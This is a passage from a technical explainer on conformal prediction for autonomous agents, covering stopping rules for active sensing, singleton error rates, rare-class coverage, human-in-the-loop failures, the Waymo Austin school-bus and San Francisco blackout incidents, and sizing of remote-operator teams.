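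In simulation, the calibrated robot needed about 71% of the allowed steps to answer 58% of questions correctly. A robot that stopped when an uncalibrated relevance score was high enough needed 85% of the steps for the same success rate. In six trials with a real robot, each rule led to four correct answers, and the calibrated rule used fewer steps in two.

Success levelled off at around 60% even when the robot used every step, mainly because the model, an open one from 2024, gave wrong answers even with the right object in view. Training it on similar questions raised success from 56% to 68%. Looking again can't correct a classifier that misreads a clear view. The coverage guarantee also doesn't always apply to the robot's final answer, because the robot guesses if the steps run out with several answers left.

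### Stopping rules that charge for each measurement

When a factory inspects semiconductor wafers, each look takes scanning time. In *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (October 2026), Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev divided images of wafers into 169 patches and trained a program to choose which patch to scan next. During training, the program lost 0.005 points for each patch it scanned and earned one point after each patch if the classifier was then right about the wafer's defects.

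A conformal rule determines when to stop scanning. For each type of defect, the classifier builds a set from the labels "present" and "absent". Scanning ends when every set contains exactly one label or no patches are left. The researchers tested the two components separately, using about 7,600 wafers.

| Choice of patches | When scanning stops | Wafers classified correctly | Patches scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
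| Random | After a fixed number | 92.8% | 61.5% |
| Learned | After a fixed number | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| Random | Conformal rule | 97.3% | 70.5% |
| Learned | Conformal rule | 97.9% | 61.4% |

With the learned choice of patches, the conformal rule added almost a percentage point of accuracy for the same amount of scanning, because easy wafers used fewer patches and hard ones got more. When the system also sent fully scanned wafers to a larger image classifier, accuracy rose to 98.4%, close to the 98.8% that this classifier achieved with full scans of every wafer. An older system, which used several networks and a separate confidence estimator, did equally well with a similar number of patches, so the conformal rule's main advantage is its simplicity. The test used stored images and counted patches, so it doesn't show how long a real scanner would take to move between them.

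Raising α from 0.05 to 0.1 in the wafer test increased the share of patches scanned from 56% to 70%, whereas in the traffic-sign test a very low α prevented decisions. Scanning increased because the undecided sets in the wafer test were mostly empty, and a larger α raises the cut-off for each label and produces more empty sets. If the cut-off for both labels is 0.9, for example, a defect with a probability of 0.8 gets neither label, and scanning continues. As with the passport photographs, a set rule with two labels amounts to a threshold on the probability, and here the system keeps scanning until the probability is high or low enough.

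### Calibrating at the moment of stopping

A cut-off calibrated on complete scans doesn't suit partial ones. Suppose that for 90% of wafers, the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.95 or more after a full scan, but only 0.70 or more after 20 patches. A cut-off of 0.95 would then exclude the true label from many sets built after 20 patches. The right cut-off also depends on how the patches are chosen, because 20 well-chosen patches contain more information than 20 random ones.

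Calibrating after exactly 20 patches isn't enough either. The system stops when the classifier is confident, which happens at different times for different wafers, and those moments aren't typical of scans in general. Dekhovich and colleagues therefore calibrated in two stages. They calculated provisional cut-offs from complete scans of one group of wafers. They then scanned a second group with the learned policy, used the provisional cut-offs to decide when to stop, and calculated the final cut-offs from the scores at those stopping points.

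The guarantee is exact only if the system keeps using the provisional cut-offs to decide when to stop. Switching to the final cut-offs changes the stopping point, which changes the scores again. Measured coverage still stayed above the target at every α tested, for example 93.3% against a target of 90%.

Another approach is to calibrate the stopping time, as Yang and Zhang (2026) do in *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing* for scanners that build up an image from successive measurements. Designers record how many measurements each calibration image needed before its error was small enough, sort these numbers, and choose a limit as they would for any conformal score. Suppose nine images needed 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20 measurements. With α = 0.2, the limit is the eighth number, 12, so 12 measurements are enough for at least 80% of new images on average.

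That limit wastes measurements on simple images and may be too low for complex ones. Yang and Zhang therefore use the first few measurements to predict how many more each image needs, and calibrate the prediction. On pictures of clothing and on brain scans, their method reached the target with fewer measurements on average. The proof for the fixed limit assumes that extra measurements never increase the error. This is reasonable for a scanner, but a vehicle's view can get worse if a lorry pulls in front of it.

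An acceptable average can hide bad early decisions, just as it can hide misses at night. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (2024) gives a stopping rule that limits, for each point in time, the average accuracy lost by stopping early across all cases decided up to then. According to the paper, a useful guarantee for each individual moment is impossible without unrealistic assumptions.

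### Moving to get a better view

Waiting improves the view only if the object is getting closer or the scene is changing, but a robot can also move. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), a vision-language model checks whether the current view is good enough to answer a question about an object. If it isn't, the model picks a direction, and the robot moves and tries again, up to a fixed number of viewpoints. *INSPECT* (2026) scores each possible viewpoint by the missing evidence it is likely to reveal, minus a penalty for distance. If no viewpoint scores high enough, the robot stays where it is or defers. Because moving step by step takes time, *A General One-Shot Multimodal Active Perception Framework for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains a robot to predict the best viewpoint and go there in one move.

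These systems don't use the size of a conformal set to choose their route. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (Siahkali, Hou and Gupta, 2026) comes closer to doing so. In its simulations, a drone has to reach the one true target among four candidates, such as a survivor among several heat sources, before its energy runs out. An existing planner keeps the drone, for as long as possible, on a path from which it can still reach every candidate. The new planner also steers this path closer to the more likely candidates, where measurements are more informative, and replans as the conformal set shrinks.

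With α = 0.1, the drone reached the true target in 61 of 100 runs, compared with 53 for the existing planner, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger in a version that used probabilities instead of sets, 53 against 33. One variant collected the most information by the researchers' measure, but it had to commit to a target after about 8 steps instead of 14 and reached the right one in only 45 runs.

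When the drone had to commit to a target, its set contained 1.06 candidates on average, yet it missed the true target in 39% of runs, so many of the single-candidate sets were probably wrong. The drone's working set excludes any candidate that has ever dropped out, and Siahkali and colleagues note that their coverage guarantee doesn't apply to it. Lowering α to 0.05, which makes candidates harder to eliminate, raised the success rate to 71%.

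The guarantee also assumes that measurements are independent over time, because the drone combines p-values by Fisher's method, which in effect multiplies them. Suppose a measurement gives the true target a p-value of 0.2, which is too high to drop it at α = 0.1. If the drone hovers and gets the same reading five times, the combined p-value is 0.097, and the drone drops the true target even though the repeated readings added no information.

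### When another look is worth the delay

The vehicle keeps moving towards the object while it looks again. At 30 frames per second, ten frames take a third of a second, during which a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 5 metres. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. With the object 30 metres ahead, it can therefore travel 7.5 metres, or 15 frames, before it has to brake. A rule with k = 10 can decide within 15 frames, but if the label changes at the eighth frame and the count restarts, the earliest decision comes at frame 17, which is too late for the vehicle to stop before reaching the object.

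At half the speed, the vehicle travels 2.5 metres in ten frames and its stopping distance is under 6 metres. It can therefore slow down while it looks, which does little harm if the object turns out to be a bag and leaves the vehicle able to stop if it doesn't.

The expected-loss rule can put a value on another look. A perfect identification of the object was worth 2.54, so no image can be worth more, and an imperfect identification may be worth far less. Suppose a closer image lets the classifier tell bags from everything else with 90% accuracy, whatever the object is. The vehicle would slow down if the answer is "bag" and stop otherwise. Its expected loss would fall from 3.36 to 3.18, so the image is worth 0.18. If the classifier were right 99% of the time, the vehicle could keep its speed after the answer "bag", and the image would be worth 1.95.

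If the delay has a loss of 0.5, the vehicle should take the second kind of image but not the first. A frame certain to repeat the previous frame's mistakes is useless, however short the delay. Another look is therefore worthwhile only if it is likely to differ from the last one, the result could change the action, and the vehicle will still have time to carry out that action.

### Ambiguity that no sensor can resolve

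More sensing helps when the robot is uncertain about the world. It can't settle which of two bowls a user means by "the bowl", unless the sensors detect a clue such as the user pointing. So KnowNo's robot asks a person, while the robot in *Explore until Confident* goes to look at the dishwasher.

The same set can come from uncertainty about what an object is or about which object a person wants. If the robot's set is {metal bowl, plastic bowl} because it sees one bowl and can't make out the material, it should move closer. If it sees both bowls clearly, it should ask the person. A robot that can't tell which situation it is in can look first, and ask only if there are two bowls.

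## How often a lone label is wrong

When the set is {bag}, the ask-a-human rule lets the vehicle keep its speed without asking, and the max-min rule treats the object as certainly a bag. Only rules that account for labels outside the set, such as the rule that adds a penalty for them, allow for the possibility that the object isn't a bag. Coverage of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of singletons are right.

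### The error rate with two classes

Suppose the classifier knows only two labels, "bag" and "animal". A set with both labels always contains the true one, and an empty set never does. Every other miss is a singleton with the wrong label. If the sets miss the true label at exactly the rate α, then

α = share of empty sets + share of singletons × singleton error rate,

which rearranges to

singleton error rate = (α − share of empty sets) ÷ share of singletons.

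With α = 5%, no empty sets and 40% singletons, 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5% of the singletons are wrong. Out of 1,000 objects, 600 get both labels and can't be misses, so all 50 misses fall among the other 400. A better classifier that returned singletons for 90% of objects would get only 5.6% of them wrong, with the same coverage.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for a conformal predictor that breaks ties at random and learns the true label after each prediction. An agent can estimate the rate by counting its sets, without knowing any true labels. If n predictions include e empty sets and s singletons, the estimate is (nα − e) ÷ s. The estimate gets noisy when α is large, because many sets are then empty and few are singletons.

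The agent can also keep separate counts for conditions it can observe, such as day and night, as long as its designers calibrated for each condition. Suppose a vehicle has 95% coverage in both conditions and returns no empty sets. If 80% of its daytime sets and 20% of its night-time sets are singletons, then about 6% of the daytime singletons and 25% of the night-time singletons are wrong. Counting can't give separate rates for bags and animals, because the vehicle can't observe how many of its empty sets came from bags.

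### A single calibration sample

According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, papers from 2016 and 2019 had already used nearly the same formula, but for classifiers that designers calibrate only once. Such a classifier's true miss rate can exceed α if the calibration sample happens to be unrepresentative, so the formula is only approximately right, and only for large samples.

Their correction is to build the sets at a stricter level,

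α − √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2h),

where h is the number of calibration examples and δ is the risk of an unlucky sample that the designer accepts. The miss rate then stays below the original α for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration samples. With α = 5%, δ = 5% and 1,000 examples, the stricter level is 1.1%. With fewer than 600 examples it would be negative, and every set would have to contain both labels.

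The stricter level determines the sets, but the limit on the singleton error rate should still use the original α. The paper's printed formula also uses the stricter level for this limit, which makes it too low. If 40% of sets in this example were singletons, the formula would give a limit of 2.8%, while the proof supports only 12.5%.

### What error-reject curves add

Lowering α reduces misses but also turns singletons into pairs. An error-reject curve plots the singleton error rate against the share of inputs without a singleton, with one point for each α.

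Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues drew such curves for three datasets. On a small dataset of chemicals, a nearest-neighbour classifier returned singletons for at most about 40% of inputs at any α, leaving the rest undecided. Some shares of undecided inputs appeared twice on the curve, with different error rates. As α rises, pairs first become singletons, and then singletons become empty sets, so a small α and a large one can produce the same number of singletons. The smaller α gives the lower error rate. On a dataset of spam emails, a random forest could reach very low error rates, though perhaps only by leaving an unacceptable share of emails undecided.

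A designer can therefore see how much autonomy a tolerable error rate allows, which may be very little.

### Three or more classes

With three possible labels, a pair can also miss the true one, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the singleton error rate. Suppose a classifier returns 400 singletons, 300 pairs and 300 full lists for 1,000 objects, and 50 of these sets miss the true label. The limit is still 50 ÷ 400 = 12.5%, but if 20 of the misses are pairs, the actual rate is 30 ÷ 400 = 7.5%.

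The limit is exact when the classifier returns either one label or all of them. For example, a classifier could return the full list for 95% of objects and a wrong singleton for the other 5%. Its coverage would be 95%, and every singleton would be wrong. No sensible classifier does this, but one that is uncertain about most of its inputs can come close to it. Full lists always contain the true label, so they keep coverage high, and the guarantee then puts almost no limit on the error rate for the few objects on which the agent acts.

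KnowNo had this problem to some degree in Liang and colleagues' household tests. It returned a single label in only 22.5% of cases, so a 15% miss rate across all cases would allow up to two thirds of those labels to be wrong. The measured share was 35.3%, which is well below that limit but more than double the 15% a user would expect from an 85% guarantee.

### Methods that produce more singletons

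An agent that asks for help less often needs more singletons, and several methods aim to provide them. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* presents one called SOCOP. Its score comes from minimizing

share of sets with several labels + λ × average set size,

while keeping the required coverage. With a very large λ, SOCOP is the plain cut-off on the probabilities. With λ = 0, it returns the top label if that label's probability is high enough and the full list otherwise, because a set with two labels then costs as much as a set with a thousand. The paper chooses a λ in between, at the point where further gains in singletons start to require much larger sets.

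The table compares the three versions at 95% coverage on ImageNet photographs, microscope images of eight classes of kidney cells, and four-option exam questions answered by a language model. The last column is 5% divided by the share of singletons, since almost no sets were empty.

| Data | Method | Average set size | Singletons | Upper limit on singleton error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet152) | Plain cut-off | 2.3 | 53.4% | 9.4% |
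| ImageNet (ResNet152) | SOCOP | 2.5 | 63.0% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet (ResNet152) | λ = 0 | 249 | 75.1% | 6.7% |
| Kidney cells | Plain cut-off | 2.6 | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Kidney cells | SOCOP | 2.8 | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Kidney cells | λ = 0 | 4.9 | 43.8% | 11.4% |
| Exam questions | Plain cut-off | 2.4 | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| Exam questions | SOCOP | 2.5 | 41.3% | 12.1% |
| Exam questions | λ = 0 | 2.6 | 45.6% | 11.0% |

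SOCOP produced many more singletons than the plain cut-off, and its sets were only slightly larger on average. The last column gives limits on how often singletons are wrong, so it doesn't show that SOCOP's singletons are also more reliable. The limit is roughly the actual rate only for λ = 0, where all the misses have to be singletons.

The actual error rate among singletons can rise while the limit on it falls. Suppose one method gives 500 singletons per 1,000 objects, 20 of them wrong, and has 30 misses among larger sets. Another gives 650 singletons, 45 of them wrong, and has 5 misses among larger sets. Both have 95% coverage. The limit falls from 10% to 7.7%, but the actual error rate rises from 4% to 6.9%. If a robot asks a human about every larger set and nobody checks the singletons, its unchecked mistakes more than double, from 20 to 45 per 1,000 objects, which is a larger proportional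 increase than in the error rate.

The paper doesn't report how often singletons are wrong, so it is unclear whether SOCOP has this effect. But it groups the ImageNet sets by size and reports the largest gap between any group's coverage and 95%. With ResNet152, that gap was 3.9 percentage points for a version of SOCOP tuned to keep it small. A gap of that size would allow up to 8.9% of singletons to be wrong, but their share of all sets already limits the error rate to 7.2%.

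*The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification* (Melki, Diallo and colleagues, 2024) also lacks this figure. It tested scores for a tractor-mounted weed-spraying robot that has to tell weeds from crops in real time. The paper's own score starts from one minus the label's probability and adds the probabilities of all higher-ranked labels, each divided by its rank. For the vehicle's object, with probabilities of 0.80 for "bag" and 0.19 for "animal", "bag" would score 0.20 and "animal" 0.81 + 0.80 = 1.61. If the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.49, "animal" would score only 0.51 + 0.50 = 1.01. The score therefore excludes the second-ranked label when the first is much more probable and tends to keep it when the two are close.

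Melki and colleagues tested about 14,800 field images in 13 classes, and at 90% coverage about half of the sets contained only one label. They consider these single-label sets ready for the robot to act on, but they measured only coverage, set size and the share of single-label sets. At 90% coverage, 10% of all sets miss the true label. If all of those misses were single-label sets, 10 ÷ 50 = 20% of the single-label sets would have been wrong, and each mistake might mean herbicide on a crop or a weed left to spread.

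Both teams had the labelled test images they needed to count wrong singletons. A designer who checks only 300 singletons and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided that later inputs resemble the test data.

### Coverage for a rare class

Even a low singleton error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a vehicle's sets have these results for 1,000 objects:

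| True label | Objects | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 780 | 20 | 97.4% |
| Animal | 200 | 18 | 91.0% |
| Pedestrian | 20 | 12 | 40.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95.0% |

The sets reach their 95% target but miss most of the pedestrians. Sadinle and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each class, which prevents this. The designers calibrate the threshold for "pedestrian" on pedestrians alone. If 95% of those pedestrians got a probability of at least 0.008 for their true label, every object with at least that probability of being a pedestrian gets "pedestrian" in its set. The object with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 would then get all three labels, and the max-min rule would stop the vehicle. But many bags would also get the label "pedestrian".

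Coverage per class also limits the worst kind of wrong singleton. Suppose 2% of objects are pedestrians and 30% of all sets are {bag}. With 95% coverage overall, every pedestrian could get the set {bag}, and 6.7% of those sets would then be pedestrians. If pedestrians have 95% coverage of their own, at most 0.1% of all objects can be pedestrians with the set {bag}, which is 0.33% of the {bag} sets. That is still too high under the loss table, where keeping speed is the better choice only below about 0.22%. With α = 3% for pedestrians, the limit would be 0.2%.

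Setting α = 3% requires at least 33 calibration pedestrians. With exactly 33, the threshold is the lowest probability that any of them received. In one calibration sample out of 20, such a threshold would miss more than 8.7% of future pedestrians, so the designers would want many more examples before relying on it.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured the effect of separate thresholds on 15 two-class datasets in which one class was rarer, such as fraudulent payments or failing truck parts. They used seven kinds of classifier and a target of 90% coverage. The last row is for a cost-sensitive threshold on the probability, without sets. They counted a missed rare case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so this rule predicts the rare class whenever that class's probability exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

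| Method | Coverage of the rare class | Average set size | Cases sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets, one threshold | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| Sets, separate thresholds | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% |
| Cost-sensitive threshold | 80.0% | 1.00 | 0% |

For truck parts, 1.7% of the cases were failures. With some classifiers, a single threshold covered less than 1% of these failures. Separate thresholds raised this to 89.8%.

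However, singletons as a whole probably became less reliable. Applying the two-class formula to the averages in the table gives a singleton error rate of about 7% with one threshold and 14% with separate ones. This is a rough estimate because the datasets are very different. The error rate rises because the overall miss rate stays near 10% while the number of singletons falls. The kind of mistake does improve, since fewer of the errors are missed rare cases.

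The cost-sensitive threshold caught 80% of the rare cases without sending anything to a human, while separate thresholds caught or flagged 92.2% but sent more than a third of all cases to a human. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a review costs. For example, if the sets reduce the loss from mistakes by an average of 0.2 per case and send 40% of cases to a human, each review has to cost less than 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, or half as much as a false alarm. Singh and colleagues report that a version of the sets that also weighs costs does better, but their figures are hard to rely on because they give the average cost of the cost-sensitive threshold as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another. They also warn that thresholds become unstable with fewer than about 50 calibration examples of a rare class, and suggest pooling similar classes when that happens.

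### Guarantees for the cases the agent acts on

A designer can choose α to limit the error rate among singletons. If 40% of sets are singletons and at most 5% of those should be wrong, α should be 5% × 0.4 = 2%. Then at most 20 of 1,000 sets miss the true label on average, and even if all 20 are among the 400 singletons, only 5% of the singletons are wrong. But lowering α to 2% also reduces the number of singletons, so α may have to be lower still.

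*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for a batch of inputs that keeps the share of reported sets that miss the true label within a target, on average. The user chooses which sets count as informative, for example those with at most one label or at most two. For a batch of 1,000, the method finds the largest k for which k inputs still have informative sets when α is the target multiplied by k ÷ 1,000. It reports only those k sets, built at that stricter level.

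The stricter level makes the method cautious when few inputs are easy. If only 20 of 1,000 objects qualify, α drops to 0.1%. Gazin and colleagues therefore offer a second version that first uses half of the calibration examples to discard inputs unlikely to qualify, which leaves a larger share of easy ones.

*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that jointly chooses which inputs to act on and which set to give each of them. It starts from the best policy when the correct probabilities are known. For each input, this policy scores every permitted set. The score rewards sets that are small and likely to be right, and penalizes those whose probability of containing the true label is below 1 − α. The policy picks the set with the highest score and acts if that score isn't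 negative. Calibration then adjusts the penalty until the guarantee also holds for estimated probabilities.

If singletons are the only permitted sets, this policy reduces to acting whenever the top label's probability is above a threshold. This is Chow's rule, with the threshold calibrated to meet an error target. So, at least when the probabilities are correct, the best way to choose singletons doesn't depend on the runner-up, and the reversals caused by counting labels disappear.

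The guarantee requires independent inputs from one unchanging source, including some for which a permitted set is likely enough to be right. If no object's top label has a true probability above 95%, a vehicle with a 5% target can comply only by never acting alone. The guarantee is an average over the cases the vehicle acts on, so the vehicle can act on some objects with a 10% chance of error as long as its labels for enough others are nearly certain to be right.

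### Acting on one case at a time

A vehicle can't wait for a batch of 1,000 objects, so it has to choose which cases to act on as they arrive. This can break exchangeability even if the original data satisfied it, because the chosen cases are no longer typical of the calibration sample. Sale and Ramdas (2025) showed in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* that an earlier method for this situation lacked the coverage it promised for the chosen cases. A valid method is to calibrate only on stored examples that the current rule would also have chosen, provided that the rule doesn't depend on those examples. To calibrate on cases it has met in use as well, the agent can keep only those that would have received the same decision as the new case at every earlier step. In a small simulation of this stricter approach, so few examples qualified that about 18% of the predictions were infinitely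 wide intervals, the numerical equivalent of returning every label.

*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) allows any selection rule. It uses a permutation test, which tries each label in turn and compares the result with reordered versions of the data. Checking every reordering is too slow, so in practice the test uses a random sample. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first calibrates the threshold for choosing cases, then the sets for the chosen cases. The sets tend to grow as the threshold admits harder cases.

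An agent that learns the true label after each action can instead correct itself as it goes. The method in *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) raises the confidence the agent needs before acting each time it acts on a wrong label, and lowers it slightly each time it acts on a right one. With a 10% error target, a wrong label raises the requirement nine times as much as a right one lowers it, so the two balance when one action in ten is wrong. In a test with two classes, the error rate among singletons stayed close to 10%, while the rate for a standard method that adjusted its threshold after every case was well above that.

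This guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but its worst-case bound is loose. With the default adjustment rate that Humbert and colleagues recommend, and a first step of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate over 10,000 actions could be 20 percentage points above the target. A run of mistakes can also raise the requirement so far that no case meets it. The agent then stops acting, receives no more labels, and never lowers the requirement. Humbert and colleagues prove that any useful method with such a guarantee carries this risk, and suggest restarting with everything the agent has learned so far.

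A target error rate for all singletons together can be met even if every error is a missed pedestrian. Humbert and colleagues' method can give errors on some classes more weight than others, so a missed pedestrian could raise the requirement much more than a missed bag. To use it, the vehicle would have to find out what the object was each time it kept its speed.

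## Whether the human answers correctly and in time

KnowNo's guarantee assumes the person always picks the right option. Operators sometimes pick the wrong one, and when many robots ask at once, the answer may come too late to be useful.

### The guarantee with a fallible human

A robot that acts on singletons and asks about everything else can fail in two ways. Its set can miss the true label, which happens in at most a share α of tasks. Or the set contains the true label among others, the robot asks, and the person picks a wrong one. Adding the two gives

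P(failure) ≤ α + h × e,

where h is the help rate and e is how often the person is wrong when asked. With α = 0.15, a help rate of 0.67 (KnowNo's rate in the kitchen) and a human error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.1835. The robot may therefore fail on about 18% of tasks instead of 15%.

Designers can lower α to offset the person's errors, but the sets then grow and the robot asks for help more often. Suppose that lowering α from 0.15 to 0.05 raises the help rate from 0.67 to 0.95. The limit on failures then drops from 18% to about 10% if the person is wrong on 5% of questions, but rises from 42% to 43% if the person is wrong on 40%. In this example, a smaller α lowers the limit only if the person is wrong on fewer than about 36% of questions.

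The error rate in the formula is for the questions the robot asks, which are harder than average. Someone who recognizes 99% of all objects might get only 90% of the ambiguous ones right. Designers can measure the rate by mixing questions with known answers into an operator's normal work. If an operator gets 59 of these right in a row, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

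If late answers also make the task fail, they count the same as wrong ones. If 5% of answers are wrong and another 10% are late, the limit is 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.15, or about 25%.

### A wrong "No" in Austin

Two incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show both kinds of failure. In both, the cars stopped and asked a human when they were unsure, though the official and company accounts don't indicate that they used prediction sets.

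The first case comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there were no crashes.

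Waymo's remote assistants don't drive the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer specific questions, and the car can reject their answers. All seven self-driving companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gave similar assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed it.

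A car could treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. Suppose the car gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time (invented figures). After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32.

With a one in three chance that children are boarding, the car should stay where it is and ask again. A second "No" from another assistant would lower the probability to about 2%, but only if the two assistants make their mistakes independently. If both see the same unclear video, the second answer would lower it much less.

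Some such incidents have causes other than wrong answers from humans. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, describes a software defect that could make a stopped car start moving again before the bus had turned off its signals. Waymo had updated the software by November 2025, but most of the violations that NHTSA is reviewing came later, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

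The NTSB has added at least one more incident, from 25 March, to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No" or name a probable cause. The final report may not appear until early 2027, since the investigation opened in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

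### Whether to show the person the set

The way a robot asks its question can change how often people answer correctly. The robot can show the person its prediction set, allow only answers from the set, or hide the set and ask an open question. Several research teams have tested these options on people who label images or text.

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, compared showing people a conformal set with showing them only the top label. In experiments with 120 participants, people did better with the sets, but some sets were too large to be useful. The researchers therefore tried a system that leaves some inputs to the person without showing a set, which allows smaller sets for the rest. Participants found these smaller sets more useful.

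Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people decide better when the length of a list of candidate labels reflects the classifier's uncertainty. Their paper, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, reports a preregistered randomized trial with tasks such as naming objects in photographs and emotions in text. Participants who saw conformal sets, which can have one label for an easy photograph and six for a hard one, were more accurate than those who saw lists of a fixed length with the same coverage.

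The benefit also depends on the images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), sets helped most with images unlike the classifier's training data, especially when the sets were small. On easy images, participants did no better with sets than with the top label alone, and sometimes did worse.

In the largest of these studies, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024), 2,751 participants labeled images. They were more accurate when they could choose only from the prediction set than when they could also choose labels outside it.

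This restriction makes α important in a new way, because the person can't be right if the set misses the true label. Their accuracy is the coverage multiplied by how often they pick the true label when it is in the set. With invented figures:

| α | Coverage | Correct when the true label is in the set | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 84% | 83.2% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 96% | 86.4% |
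| 0.20 | 80% | 99% | 79.2% |

The best α here is 0.10. Smaller values leave too many wrong candidates in the set, and larger ones remove the right answer too often. An earlier paper, *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri et al., 2023), gives a method for finding a good value.

A person who is allowed to choose a label outside the set does better than this only if they do so mainly when the set omits the true label. At α = 0.10, someone who is right 93% of the time when the set contains the true label and 50% of the time when it doesn't would be right 88.7% of the time overall. The 2,751-person study's result suggests that its participants often rejected sets that contained the true label.

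That result may not carry over to a vehicle's operator. The study counted all mistakes equally, but the restriction is most harmful when the missing label is "pedestrian". An operator who sees a person on the road and can only answer "bag" or "animal" can't prevent an accident. The vehicle should therefore show the short list but also let the operator name something else or tell it to stop, as KnowNo does.

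Hiding the set from the operator makes sense if the vehicle will combine the answer with its own probabilities, as in the school bus calculation. An operator who has seen the classifier's suggestion may repeat it, and the vehicle would then count the same evidence twice. An open question gets a more independent opinion, but the operator may take longer to answer.

### Late answers in San Francisco

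On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars sometimes also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

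Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until it gets an answer, so some cars stayed at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. This total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, not only stops at dark lights. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars.

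CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, reporting that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. The two causes need different remedies, because more assistants can clear a backlog but can't help a car with no connection.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles on the road, and each asks one question every two hours. If an operator takes 30 seconds to answer each question, the fleet's 500 questions an hour require about 4.2 operators working without a break.

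Five operators could do the work, but many vehicles would have to wait, because questions sometimes arrive close together. Standard queueing formulas give these results if questions arrive at random and answer times vary around 30 seconds:

| Operators on duty | Questions that have to wait | Average wait over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 22 seconds |
| 6 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 7% | 0.6 seconds |

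Eight operators therefore seem ample. If the vehicles ask independently, the number of questions in an hour will usually be close to 500 and will almost never exceed 600.

Then the power fails, and each vehicle sends ten questions per hour of driving. Answering them without a backlog would take about 83 operators. The eight on duty can answer 16 questions a minute. After ten minutes, about 730 of the 1,000 vehicles would be waiting for an answer. The queue would level off because waiting vehicles send no new questions, but by then only about 96 vehicles would be moving at any time. Each would drive for six minutes and then wait for almost an hour.

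The company couldn't have predicted this from its average demand. One such hour in a year would raise the average from 500 questions an hour to about 501. The estimate of 600 for an extreme hour also fails, because it assumes that vehicles need help for unrelated reasons. A blackout, a flood or a faulty software update affects many vehicles at once. The company has to plan for such events by estimating, for example, how many questions the fleet would produce if all the traffic lights went dark.

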